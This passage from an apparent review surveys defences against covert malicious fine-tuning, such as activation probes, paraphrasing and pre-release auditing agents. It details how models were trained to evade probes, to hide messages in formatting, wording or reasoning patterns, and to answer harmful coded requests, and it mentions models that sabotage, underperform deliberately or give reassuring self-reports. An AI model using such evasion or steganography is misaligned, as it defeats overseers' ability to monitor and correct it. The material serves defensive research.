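The follow-up used the linear embedding probe and added a second probe, a small neural network that can also detect nonlinear patterns. Each probe missed one of the five leaking models, but they missed different ones. The researchers then trained the models further to keep leaking while evading detection by the linear probe. After that, neither probe flagged any of the models.

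| Model | Flagged before | Secrets leaked intact before | Flagged after | Secrets leaked intact after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | By both probes | 40.0% | No | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | By the linear probe | 52.5% | No | 72.7% |
| Ministral 8B | By both probes | 61.5% | No | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | By the neural network | 51.5% | No | 68.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | By both probes | 37.5% | No | 58.2% |

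The neural-network probe was not used in the training, so a defender cannot rely on switching to a probe that the attacker has not seen. Making the probe larger helped only with Phi-4, which a very large version caught. The models also remained useful, with average scores on six standard tests of ability between 1.3 and 8.3 percentage points lower than those of the original models.

The models leaked secrets successfully more often after the extra training. The researchers had deliberately stopped the earlier training once a model could leak about half of its secrets, before it reached its limit, so the increase does not show that hiding from a probe makes a model better at leaking.

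The rule for flagging a model also affects the result. For each layer, the researchers measured how well a probe recovered secrets from the original model and set a threshold that this model would exceed by chance 5% of the time. They flagged a leaking model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they tracked, normally four, so a model that failed to exceed it at even one layer would go undetected.

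This makes it easier to conclude that a model evaded detection. If the four layers were independent, the original model would exceed all four thresholds only about six times in a million. Layers of the same model are closely related, so the true rate is higher, but still much lower than 5%. A provider that flagged a model when any one layer exceeded its threshold would catch more leaks, but could wrongly flag up to 20% of unmodified models. Westphal and colleagues chose to require all four layers because false accusations harm innocent customers. They say, based on measurements at individual layers, that the evasion was not limited to one layer, but all the verdicts in the table use the four-layer rule.

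This study and the earlier one tested the probes only on leaking models and the originals, not on harmless fine-tuned models. A help-desk model that has learned to keep track of order numbers might also retain random strings from its prompts, and the test might then flag an honest customer. The missing baseline that weakens tests on the text may therefore weaken the probes too.

McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, also found that models can be trained to evade activation monitors not used in that training. Stronger monitors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models can partly do this without special training. When prompted, they could control their activations well enough to evade simple probes and the newer tools that describe activations in English. The paper notes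 that leading AI companies already use activation probes as safeguards.

The attacker in the June study needed control over the training process to carry out the extra training, whereas a customer of a fine-tuning API can only upload examples. It is unclear whether examples alone could have the same effect. The study is more directly relevant to an organisation that downloads a model from a stranger and runs it on its own computers, which is the situation Westphal and colleagues describe.

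### Slack in wording

The evasive models still had to get the secret into their output, so the information must have passed through their activations. Westphal and colleagues' explanation of where it could have gone depends on what they call slack, the freedom to vary a text's wording without changing its meaning. For example, "Can you help me fix my bike?" and "My bike is broken, any ideas?" mean much the same thing, but a model's activations will differ slightly between them.

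The theory divides the activations into two parts, which together determine the output. One part, A, normally reflects the text's content, C. The other, N, reflects only variation in the prompt's wording. The secret, S, is chosen at random, so it is unrelated to the wording.

A successful evader has to meet two conditions. Someone who can decode the output must be able to recover the secret with at most δ bits of uncertainty. For any given content, the activations A must also have the same distribution as in the original model, whatever the secret is. The second condition is Cachin's definition of perfect security, applied to activations instead of text.

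The first theorem shows that the secret must then be in the combination of A and N:

I(S; A, N) − I(S; A) − I(S; N) ≥ H(S | C) − δ

Here I is the number of bits one variable reveals about another, and H(S | C) is the uncertainty about the secret S given only the content C. The left side, which the paper calls synergy, is the information A and N provide together beyond what each provides alone.

N reveals nothing about the secret, because it depends only on wording. A reveals nothing beyond what the content does, because its distribution is the same for every secret. But A and N together determine the output, and the output reveals all but δ bits of the secret, so those bits must be in the relationship between A and N.

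For example, suppose the secret is whether two coins landed on the same side. You can't infer the answer from either coin alone, but you can from both together. A probe that uses only individual activations, or simple sums of them, can miss this kind of pattern. A more flexible probe could find it in principle, but would need many more examples.

The second theorem says when this kind of hiding must fail. Its proof establishes that

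I(S; A | C) ≥ H(S | C) − H(N | A, C) − δ

The left side is how much someone who already knows the content can learn about the secret from A. The remaining slack, H(N | A, C), is the uncertainty about N for someone who knows A and the content. If the slack is smaller than H(S | C) − δ, the right side is positive, so A must depend on the secret and A's distribution cannot match the original model's.

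For example, four random printable characters contain about 26.3 bits. Suppose the content gives no information about them and the output leaves 2 bits uncertain. If the prompts allow only 10 bits of slack, A must reveal at least 14.3 bits of the secret, but if they allow 40 bits, the theorem guarantees nothing. The slack works rather like the key of a one-time pad, which has to be as long as the message to hide all of it.

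The theorems do not guarantee that a particular probe will find what A reveals, because the dependence can be too complicated for a linear formula or a small network to capture. The division into A and N is also an idealisation, because nobody can identify which activations belong to each part, and Westphal and colleagues do not measure how many bits of slack their prompts contain. However, the attacker's conditions restrict only what A shows, and they acknowledge that a strong enough detector with access to all the activations could in principle recover the secret even from a perfect evader.

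### Prompts from a single template

The second theorem suggests testing the model on prompts with almost no slack as a countermeasure. Westphal and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", varying only the task and its object. They planted random secrets as before and gradually replaced the varied prompts in each batch of 2,000 with these.

The probes recovered more from the evasive models as the number of template prompts increased. Eventually, both the linear probe and the neural network clearly distinguished all five models from the originals. The models still leaked at nearly the same rate, with between 52% and 77% of secrets getting through intact, so the template had exposed the leak without stopping it.

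The prompts can be too uniform. When the researchers kept the whole prompt fixed and varied only the secret, the probes also recovered a lot of information from the original models, because their activations then mostly reflected the secret too. A high score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the original model's score on the same prompts.

This also suggests a simpler explanation for the template's success. Varied prompts change the activations in many ways unrelated to the secret, which makes the secret harder to detect with a probe trained on 1,600 examples. Uniform prompts remove much of this noise, which should help a probe whether or not the model hides secrets as the theory describes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the countermeasure than for the theory behind it.

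The models had not been trained to resist template prompts, so the countermeasure has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. The defender would have some advantages, because templates are easy to write and the attacker would not know which one to prepare for. If the theory is right, any template with little enough slack should expose some trace of the secret. But the attacker could try to make that trace too complicated for the defender's probes to detect.

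### From leaked secrets to harmful answers

A model that leaks secrets and a model that answers harmful requests in code both have to process information that their text does not openly show. Evidence about one applies only partly to the other, because the defender is looking for different things.

In the planted-secret test, the string is irrelevant to the visible task, so its presence in the activations is suspicious in itself. The presence of a request's meaning is not suspicious, because every model represents what its user asks for, so a probe for harm has to distinguish harmful meanings from harmless ones. There is also no known answer to compare against when the customer writes the request. The planted-secret test evaluates a whole model using a thousand or more prompts, whereas a probe for harm can classify a single message as it arrives.

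Harmful answers are easier to monitor than leaked secrets in one respect. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, as they do when planting secrets, because a customer who wants a harmful answer has to send the model a request in the right code. A probe that runs on all of the customer's traffic will therefore measure the model's activations on that request, even if the provider knows nothing about the code.

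The theorems are less useful for harmful answers. They assume that the secret is random and unrelated to the rest of the prompt, which may not be true of a hidden request. A request also contains more information than a four-character secret (60 letters of English contain about 90 bits, at 1.5 bits per letter), so the model would need more slack to hide all of it. But the theorem guarantees only that some of it will show, and that might be the name of a city rather than the plan to attack it.

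The evasive models' success also shows that a high score may mean little for probes for detecting harm, including CIFR's, once an attacker trains against them.

The template method could be adapted to harmful requests if the provider has learned the customer's code, for example from the training file. The provider could encode pairs of requests that differ in a single word, like the bomb and bread requests of Wang and colleagues, send them to the customer's model, and check whether a probe separates them.

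## Experiments with paraphrasing the output

A paraphrasing defence has a trusted model reword every output, so the provider does not have to detect or decode hidden messages. How well this works depends mostly on whether the message is in a cipher, the choice of words or the meaning.

### What rewording removes

Paraphrasing helps least against ciphers, because a paraphraser that can't read a text may just copy it. The provider would do better to block scrambled text, which it can identify by counting characters per token. A capable paraphraser might decode a simple cipher rather than copy it. The customer would then receive the harmful answer in plain English, unless the provider ran its usual content filter on the paraphrased text.

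Paraphrasing can remove a message carried by word choice. Suppose a model hides one bit in each choice between "big" and "large". If the paraphraser always picks between them at random, the message is lost. If it keeps the original word half the time and picks at random otherwise, 75% of the bits will still be correct. Each choice can then carry 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits, where H(0.25) is the entropy of an error that occurs a quarter of the time. Light paraphrasing therefore means the model needs more text to send the message, but does not prevent it from doing so. A code that depends on the position of each word is more fragile, because one added word shifts every word after it.

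A message can also be hidden in a text's content, such as which facts a summary includes or how favourably it describes someone's career. A faithful paraphraser has to preserve that content. In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) found that messages carried by overall meaning survived rewording of up to half the text, while word-level messages quickly became unreadable.

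### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made the first detailed measurements in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*. They were worried about models that conceal their reasoning from developers, but they tested answers to users' questions. In each test, a program hid a random string of bits in an answer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after rewording. The questions were 256 open-ended instructions and 254 maths problems.

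The programs could use language models in any way and did not depend on what a model could learn by itself. Roger and Greenblatt did this to avoid underestimating future models. In most tests GPT-4 wrote the original answers, so the paraphraser was the weaker model and less likely to recognise a hidden message and pass it on.

They measured how much information got through by counting how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If a string has n bits and the decoder recovers a share f of strings perfectly, then for long strings the average is approximately

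C ≈ f · n − H(f)

where H(f) = f · log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) · log₂[1/(1 − f)]. The second term is there because the receiver doesn't know which strings are correct. For example, if one 30-bit string in twenty gets through, the average is 1.5 − 0.29 ≈ 1.2 bits per answer. The formula treats every imperfect string as completely scrambled, so it somewhat underestimates what survives. A low average can also include an occasional complete leak.

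Paraphrasing reduced the hidden information to an average of less than 2 bits per answer in almost every case, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the hiding methods that damaged the quality of the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

Some of the surviving messages were in invented names. In one story, the paraphraser kept the town name "NNOLMH", presumably because it could not detect that the name was arbitrary. Such a message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not. If each independently detects a share q of n-bit messages, an average of about n · q · (1 − q) bits per message gets through. With 30-bit messages and q = 90%, that is 2.7 bits. A filter for suspicious-looking text can remove the most obvious cases, but a version of this method that avoided looking suspicious still got about 2 bits through per answer.

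At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 600-bit message (75 eight-bit characters) would need about 200 kilobytes of text, or roughly 200 answers of the length in these experiments. Without a paraphraser, the models that Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned for *TrojanStego* hid one bit per token, so the same message would take 600 tokens, or about 3 kilobytes.

A detailed answer to a harmful request would usually be longer than a password. At 1.5 bits per letter, a page of 3,000 letters contains about 4,500 bits and would need 1.5 megabytes of reworded text, at 3 bits per kilobyte. A 30-bit password would need only 10 kilobytes. Paraphrasing should therefore be much better at stopping long instructions than small leaks, though the rate of 3 bits per kilobyte describes the methods tested in 2023 and is not an upper limit.

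Rewording barely affected the quality of the maths answers, but it lowered scores on open-ended tasks by 8%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded GPT-4's maths answers, they kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers. A weaker trusted model can therefore sometimes reword a stronger model's work without losing what makes it better. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this may stop being true if the gap between the two models becomes large.

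### Six codes in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on models they had fine-tuned to hide a message. They trained the models on example answers, as a customer of a fine-tuning API would. The models, based on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, summarised loan applications. Each summary secretly encoded whether the applicant was English or Welsh, a payload of one bit. In this artificial dataset, nationality determined the correct decision on the loan. A decoder trained on the code could therefore always make the correct decision, whereas a reader who relied on the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time.

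The original Qwen3 paraphrased the outputs using two prompts. With the mild prompt, it had to keep every detail and standardise the style. With the aggressive prompt, it had to disrupt every possible hiding place, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the meaning. The decoders were 100% accurate on all six codes before the outputs were paraphrased.

| Difference between the two kinds of summary | Decoder accuracy after mild rewording | Decoder accuracy after aggressive rewording |
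|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical remarks about missing information | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Guessing gets 50% right, and by that standard the mild prompt defeated only the code based on active and passive sentences. It left the headings unchanged, although a provider could standardise those with a simple program. The aggressive prompt weakened all the codes based on formatting or wording, but it did not always erase them. For instance, a receiver who reversed the decoder's answers for the code based on "employment" and "job" would be right 62% of the time.

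Neither prompt had much effect on the two codes based on meaning. The steganographic gap, which measures how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than one who doesn't, also stayed about the same for both codes. A provider can therefore use the gap to help check whether a paraphraser has removed a message or only made the text worse.

Aggressive rewording also damaged the summaries. For each prompt, the same Qwen3 model compared 600 summaries with their reworded versions. It judged that the mild prompt had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive prompt in 84%. In one example, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000". In another, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure, a twelvefold error.

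These errors affected decisions even when there was no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to make loan decisions from ordinary summaries and tested it on 2,000 of them. Aggressive rewording lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications that should be rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had made unfavourable details vaguer or left them out, which made the model more likely to approve loans. A bank would probably worry more about these errors than the small drop in overall accuracy suggests.

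Anwar and colleagues note that codes which emerge on their own during training may be noisier and easier to disrupt than the ones they planted. This does little to help a fine-tuning API provider, because a malicious customer plants the code deliberately. The paper's other caveat, which matters more, is that loan summaries leave a lot of room for choices of emphasis, while some tasks leave less.

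### Patterns of reasoning

A message can also be hidden in how a model reasons. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) prompted open-weight models to hide bits in their written reasoning on maths and science problems. Each step carried one bit, depending on whether it mentioned a way the approach might fail. A typical reasoning trace had four to six steps. For comparison, the researchers hid bits in the same way using stock phrases associated with such warnings.

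The researchers first told each model to reword the traces but keep their meaning. Then, for three of the models, they told the paraphraser which pattern of reasoning to remove. The table shows how often the receiver recovered the entire message on the science problems.

| Model | Stock phrases, ordinary rewording | Reasoning pattern, ordinary rewording | Reasoning pattern, targeted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
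| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.9% | 99.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.3% | 91.9% | 20.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 76.3% | 89.4% | 19.7% |

Ordinary rewording had little effect on the reasoning pattern in these problems. It was more effective on the maths problems, where 30% to 86% of messages coded this way survived, depending on the model. The pattern survived better than the stock phrases in every comparison. The phrases also survived surprisingly often, probably because a phrase such as "let's check" has a meaning that a faithful paraphraser will express in other words.

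Targeted rewording reduced the share of complete messages by 58 to 72 percentage points. When the exact version of Roger and Greenblatt's formula is applied to the average message length, the channel shrinks from about 4 bits per trace to between 0.2 and 0.9. However, the defender had to know the pattern, and Zhou and May tested the targeted defence on only one pattern and one set of problems.

The results also depended on the paraphraser. When Zhou and May had MiMo reword the other models' traces on the maths problems, the share of messages that survived rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 38 for DeepSeek. A provider therefore can't assume that a result with one paraphraser will hold for another.

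Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to make hidden information readable. They used models that kept track of coin flips with code words, and rewarded the paraphraser for closing the gap in task performance between a reader that knew the code words and one that did not. They also penalised it when the rewording changed the informed reader's answer. The training nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the uninformed reader. Such a paraphraser could help a provider read a hidden message as well as block it, but training it requires a reader that knows the code and a task on which to compare the two readers.

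### From reasoning traces to customers' models

The experiments on reasoning and on fine-tuned models both show that a message carried by meaning can survive a faithful paraphrase. Their numbers are less likely to apply to covert malicious fine-tuning. Zhou and May's models followed a prompt instead of learning a code through fine-tuning, and a customer's model may write short answers with no visible reasoning steps. Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment is closer to covert malicious fine-tuning, but it hid one bit per summary, and a harmful answer needs hundreds or thousands of bits.

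The right time to reword also differs. A model that hides its reasoning needs the message only until it reaches a conclusion, which it can state openly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that rewording the finished text would destroy the hidden steps but keep the conclusion. The defender therefore has to reword often while the model is still reasoning. A message to a customer has to survive until delivery, so the provider can reword the finished answer.

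Developers can also use paraphrasing to test whether a model depends on hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned copies of an earlier version of a model on the model's reasoning traces, either original or reworded. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the rewording. If the copy trained on reworded traces does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. A provider can't easily run this test on a customer's outputs because it has no access to the person who decodes them.

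An attacker who uses a fine-tuning API can adapt to the paraphraser by reading the reworded text, seeing what survives, and fine-tuning another model. Roger and Greenblatt did not give their hiding methods this advantage. They assumed that the defender could improve the paraphraser after the model was finished, so they left out methods that exploit its particular weaknesses. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewording disrupted a code that pairs of AI agents had already developed, but that three new pairs learned to communicate when their messages were reworded from the start. Those agents were not fine-tuned and sent one of only four possible messages at a time, so the result doesn't show that a customer could get long answers through.

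The provider can change its paraphraser too, but must choose how capable to make it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that a weak paraphraser may miss important content, while a copy of the suspect model might cooperate with the original. A fine-tuning API provider can reduce the risk of cooperation by using a model that the customer has never trained, but a weak paraphraser may still miss content, particularly in specialised work.

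### The cost to customers

Customers often fine-tune a model to write in a particular style, such as a company's own voice, and a general-purpose paraphraser may remove that style. Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to reduce quality when the wording itself matters, as in poetry or in editing a text for clarity.

Rewording can make structured text useless. Changing one letter in a protein sequence produces the sequence of a different protein, and renaming a field in a data file can break the software that reads it. In computer code, the paraphraser may fail to determine whether two function calls can be swapped safely. It may also flag a large prime number in a cryptographic program as a possible hidden message but be unable to generate a suitable replacement.

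If the paraphraser leaves such strings unchanged, a hidden message can survive in them. A protein sequence can carry up to 4.3 bits per letter, so 140 letters could hold the 600-bit message that would otherwise need 200 kilobytes of reworded prose. A provider could check whether the sequence resembles a known protein, but a customer who designs new proteins would have good reasons to produce one that does not. For code, Roger and Greenblatt suggest enforcing standards that limit arbitrary choices, such as a rule that prime numbers must come from a common library. This would keep the code more useful than free rewording would.

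Paraphrasing also makes answers more expensive and slower. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword GPT-4's answers would have added about 5% to the price. It would have added about 50% to the waiting time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast. The prices are out of date, but a second model still has to process every answer.

A provider might try to spare most customers these drawbacks by rewording only suspicious answers. Dimgba and Williams tested this on the 104 synonym messages from their detection experiment. Rewriting every answer prevented complete recovery of 103 of them. Rewriting only the answers that their detector flagged at its strict threshold prevented complete recovery of just one. The sensitive threshold gave better protection but led to rewriting a third of the answers that contained no message. Selective rewording therefore depends on detecting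 messages, which is the problem the defence was meant to avoid.

The provider could instead decide whether to paraphrase based on what each model is used for. It could paraphrase everything from a model that answers questions about train tickets, where customers would lose little, and rely on other monitors for models that produce code or protein sequences. This avoids judging each answer separately, but the provider would have to check that an exempt model's outputs match its stated purpose.

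## Audits that question the model before release

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, the provider can audit it to decide whether the customer should get it. The audit can use the customer's training file and put any question to the original model or the fine-tuned one. The provider has more time and evidence at this stage than after release, when filters, probes and paraphrasers have to handle the customer's messages as they arrive.

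### Why plain questions miss the code

A standard safety test sends a model harmful requests in plain English and counts how many it answers. Covert malicious fine-tuning does not necessarily raise that number. In the test that Halawi and colleagues used, the original GPT-4 complied with 0.6% of the harmful requests and their covertly fine-tuned version complied with none, so a provider comparing the two would have judged the fine-tuned model slightly safer.

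Harmless fine-tuning can raise a model's compliance with harmful requests above that of a model with a hidden trigger. In audits by Egler and colleagues, a model with a hidden trigger phrase complied with 6.33% of harmful test requests when the phrase was absent and 40.33% when it was present. A model fine-tuned on protein data complied with 7.33%, as did one fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. A provider that tested without the phrase and rejected every model above 7% would have rejected both harmless models and accepted the one with the trigger.

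A canary query therefore has to be written in the customer's code, and sometimes it also needs the instruction that the customer puts at the start of each conversation. The training file usually contains both the code and the instruction.

### Asking in the customer's code

The auditor first tries to work out from the training file the rule that turns plain text into code. It then writes a harmful test question in that code and sends it to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the original model never learned the code, it will usually reply that it can't understand the message, or answer with nonsense. If the fine-tuned model replies in code, the auditor decodes the reply and checks whether it would help someone do harm.

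By questioning both the original model and the fine-tuned one, an auditor can separate what the fine-tuning added from what the original already did. The decoded reply is also unusually good evidence because anyone who has the rule can decode it again with a short program, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the auditor's reading.

A harmless question in the same code is a useful second test. If the model can't answer it, its failure to answer the harmful one means little. The harmless question also helps with customers who teach a model a code for innocent reasons, such as a puzzle game. Halawi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4 on only harmless coded text, and it still complied with 25.8% of harmful coded requests, so one harmful answer does not prove bad intent. But that version would answer about five of 20 harmful test questions, while the version they trained to do harm would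 answer nearly all of them.

The comparison is less informative when the original model already knows the code. When Egler and colleagues' agent audited the harmless Alpaca model, it asked in ROT-13 for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned one listed items such as "vandalism" and "graffiti". This showed that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, but not that anyone had hidden a code in it. A harmful answer should count as stronger evidence of a hidden code when the code comes from the customer's own training file.

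### An auditing agent

Egler and colleagues automated this procedure in October 2025. Their auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools and no special training. It investigated each model in whatever order it chose, then gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested it on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were attacks:

- Two models learned the codes from Halawi and colleagues, one a letter substitution and the other verse with the message in the last word of each line.
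- Two dropped their refusals under a particular standing instruction.
- One learned from a file in which ten harmful examples sat among 990 ordinary ones.
- Two learned to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects as well. One of them did so only after a trigger phrase.
- One learned from lists of numbers written by a misbehaving model. Such lists can pass on the misbehaviour even though they look meaningless.

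The five harmless models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of helpful answers), protein data, Kashmiri text, and insecure code labelled as teaching material. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack files. In the file with ten planted examples, it flagged some of the ordinary text but none of the planted text.

The agent could read training examples one at a time or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model. It could question both models and write Python programs to encode and decode text. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to the suspected attack, for instance by writing every request in the customer's code. For each set of tools, Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model, for a total of 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones.

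The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
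| The same with Python (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with a super-agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the model barely helped an agent that had not seen the training data, because it had no basis for choosing questions. The adapted test helped most at low false positive rates.

For the last row, ten agents audited a model separately. An eleventh, the super-agent, read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. It could also read their full transcripts. With no false alarms allowed, this raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% without any new tools. A single agent may fixate on a few examples, and reviewing ten different investigations can correct this.

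These rates are averages over eight attacks, only two of which used codes. With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time, but it caught the number lists least often. The verse was harder than the letter substitution, which requires only a table of 26 pairs. To use the verse, the agent has to keep the words of a message in order across many lines. In one audit of the verse model, the agent avoided writing verse by asking a harmful question in plain English, under a standing instruction from the training file. The original model refused, while the fine-tuned one answered in verse, which the agent could then decode.

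The training files also helped because some examples paired plain text with its coded version, so the agent could learn the code from the same translations as the model. Other training files may be less helpful.

An audit that used both data and questions took about 20 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the ten audits a super-agent bases its verdict on would add less than a tenth to the cost of a job, not counting the super-agent's own work.

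### What a hundred harmless audits can show

With 100 audits of harmless models, a false positive rate of 1% is a single false alarm. The agent with all tools scored 90 of the 160 audits of attacked models at 9 or above, along with one audit of a harmless model. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the false alarm but leaves only ten correct detections. Allowing one false alarm instead of none therefore raises the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%.

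The same fragility probably explains why removing Python seems to cut the rate from 56.2% to 4.2%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the two sets of tools perform almost identically. Without Python, at least one harmless audit must have received the top score, which spoils the result at the strict end. (The 4.2% itself corresponds to 6.7 audits out of 160, so Egler and colleagues probably interpolated between two thresholds. A provider could not choose a threshold in between.)

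One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between 0.03% and 5.4%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be about 3%. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the audits as independent, when the 100 audits cover only five harmless models, with 20 audits each. A provider needs to know what share of harmless customers' models would set off an alarm. If none of the five did, the true share could still be as high as 45%.

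Other audits have used even fewer harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. By the same calculation, zero false alarms on two models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

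The agent had good reason to give some harmless models high scores. The protein model answered questions about using proteins as weapons, which the original model had refused to do, and the agent scored it 6. The Kashmiri model tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, though mostly incoherently, and scored 4. Egler and colleagues count an alarm over such a model as false because nobody meant any harm. But a provider that wants to keep unsafe models off its service regardless of the customer's intent might count it as a success.

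More capable auditors won't necessarily reduce these alarms. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, showed that tools which produce accurate evidence often fail to improve an agent's results. The agent may use them too little, fail to pick out the relevant evidence or draw the wrong conclusion. In the fine-tuning audits, extra tools also raised the scores of some harmless models, because the agent got better at finding small weaknesses. When Egler and colleagues tried other models as the auditor, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave harmless models suitably low scores but could not get the attacked ones to misbehave. Claude was best at exposing attacks but also raised more false alarms. A leading model of late 2026 would probably handle the verse much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but it would also be better at getting a harmless model to give a harmful answer.

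### When malicious jobs are rare

Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the audits flag about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only about 5% of the flagged jobs are malicious.

The tools that caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms might do much better, but that depends on a false positive rate that 100 audits can't measure:

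| True false positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 82% |

To show with 95% confidence that an audit's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a provider would have to test about 3,000 harmless models and get no false alarms. It could use past customers' models, but if one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, about three of the 3,000 would be too.

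Auditing every flagged model a second time would probably remove fewer false alarms than it would if the two audits made independent errors, because both rely on the same evidence. If the agent flags a harmless protein model once, it will probably flag it again, and it will miss an attack it can't understand both times. With independent errors, requiring both audits to raise an alarm would cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 32%. The provider would then flag 32 malicious jobs and ten harmless ones, so about three in four alarms would be real.

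The second check should therefore use different evidence. For coded attacks, a human reviewer can do this check quickly, because the agent's report should contain the rule, the coded reply and the decoded text. Among about 1,000 alarms, those that include harmful instructions in the customer's code are the easiest to confirm. An alarm about vaguely weaker refusals takes longer to settle.

### Models that describe what they have learned

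An auditor that can't work out the code can still ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned. As with self-judgement, though, the customer may have trained the model to give a reassuring answer. Introspection adapters are meant to get an honest answer by modifying the model before the auditor questions it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider can add to a model and later remove.

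In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. For example, one version played down fire risks, and another added errors when asked to correct spelling. The researchers trained a single adapter to make any of these versions describe its own behaviour, then trained it further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. The provider needs to train an adapter only once for each original model, and can then apply it to every customer's version with little extra computation.

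Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in different ciphers. The adapter's own training involved no coded text. The researchers asked each model a fixed set of general questions about its behaviour, and another language model condensed the answers into five guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the five was right. Over five runs per model, the average success rate was 57.8%, and seven of the nine models had at least one success. Individual answers were right 7% to 28% of the time.

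The successful reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages, so the models never learned to produce them. A provider would learn that the model answers harmful requests, but not how to make it do so. If the auditor has failed to work out the code, this still gives a reason to keep looking.

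The result comes without a false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters often invent behaviours for models that have none of the behaviours used in training, and they had no harmless fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to use as controls. About 100 of the training models played harmful roles, and each run allowed five guesses, so a harmless customer's model might also have been described as answering harmful requests. Seven out of nine could be a strong result or a nearly worthless one, depending on how often that happens. In a related test with the adapter, 33.0% of answers from two deliberately underperforming models reported deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of answers from models with other faults.

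There is better evidence that adapters can overcome training against disclosure. The 56 models from Anthropic had all been trained not to disclose their hidden behaviours. An auditing agent with the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next best tool. However, the models had not been trained to resist an adapter. A customer of a fine-tuning API would not have the adapter to train against, but might guess how it worked.

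Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, caution against assuming that models really observe their internal states when they report on themselves, but a provider only needs the reports to be accurate.

Accuracy was modest when researchers tried the idea on ordinary models. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's responses to 1,523 safety test requests in 13 categories, such as violence and fraud. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their new type of adapter receives the original model's computation and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table gives the share of correct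 reports on models not used in training.

| Method | Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
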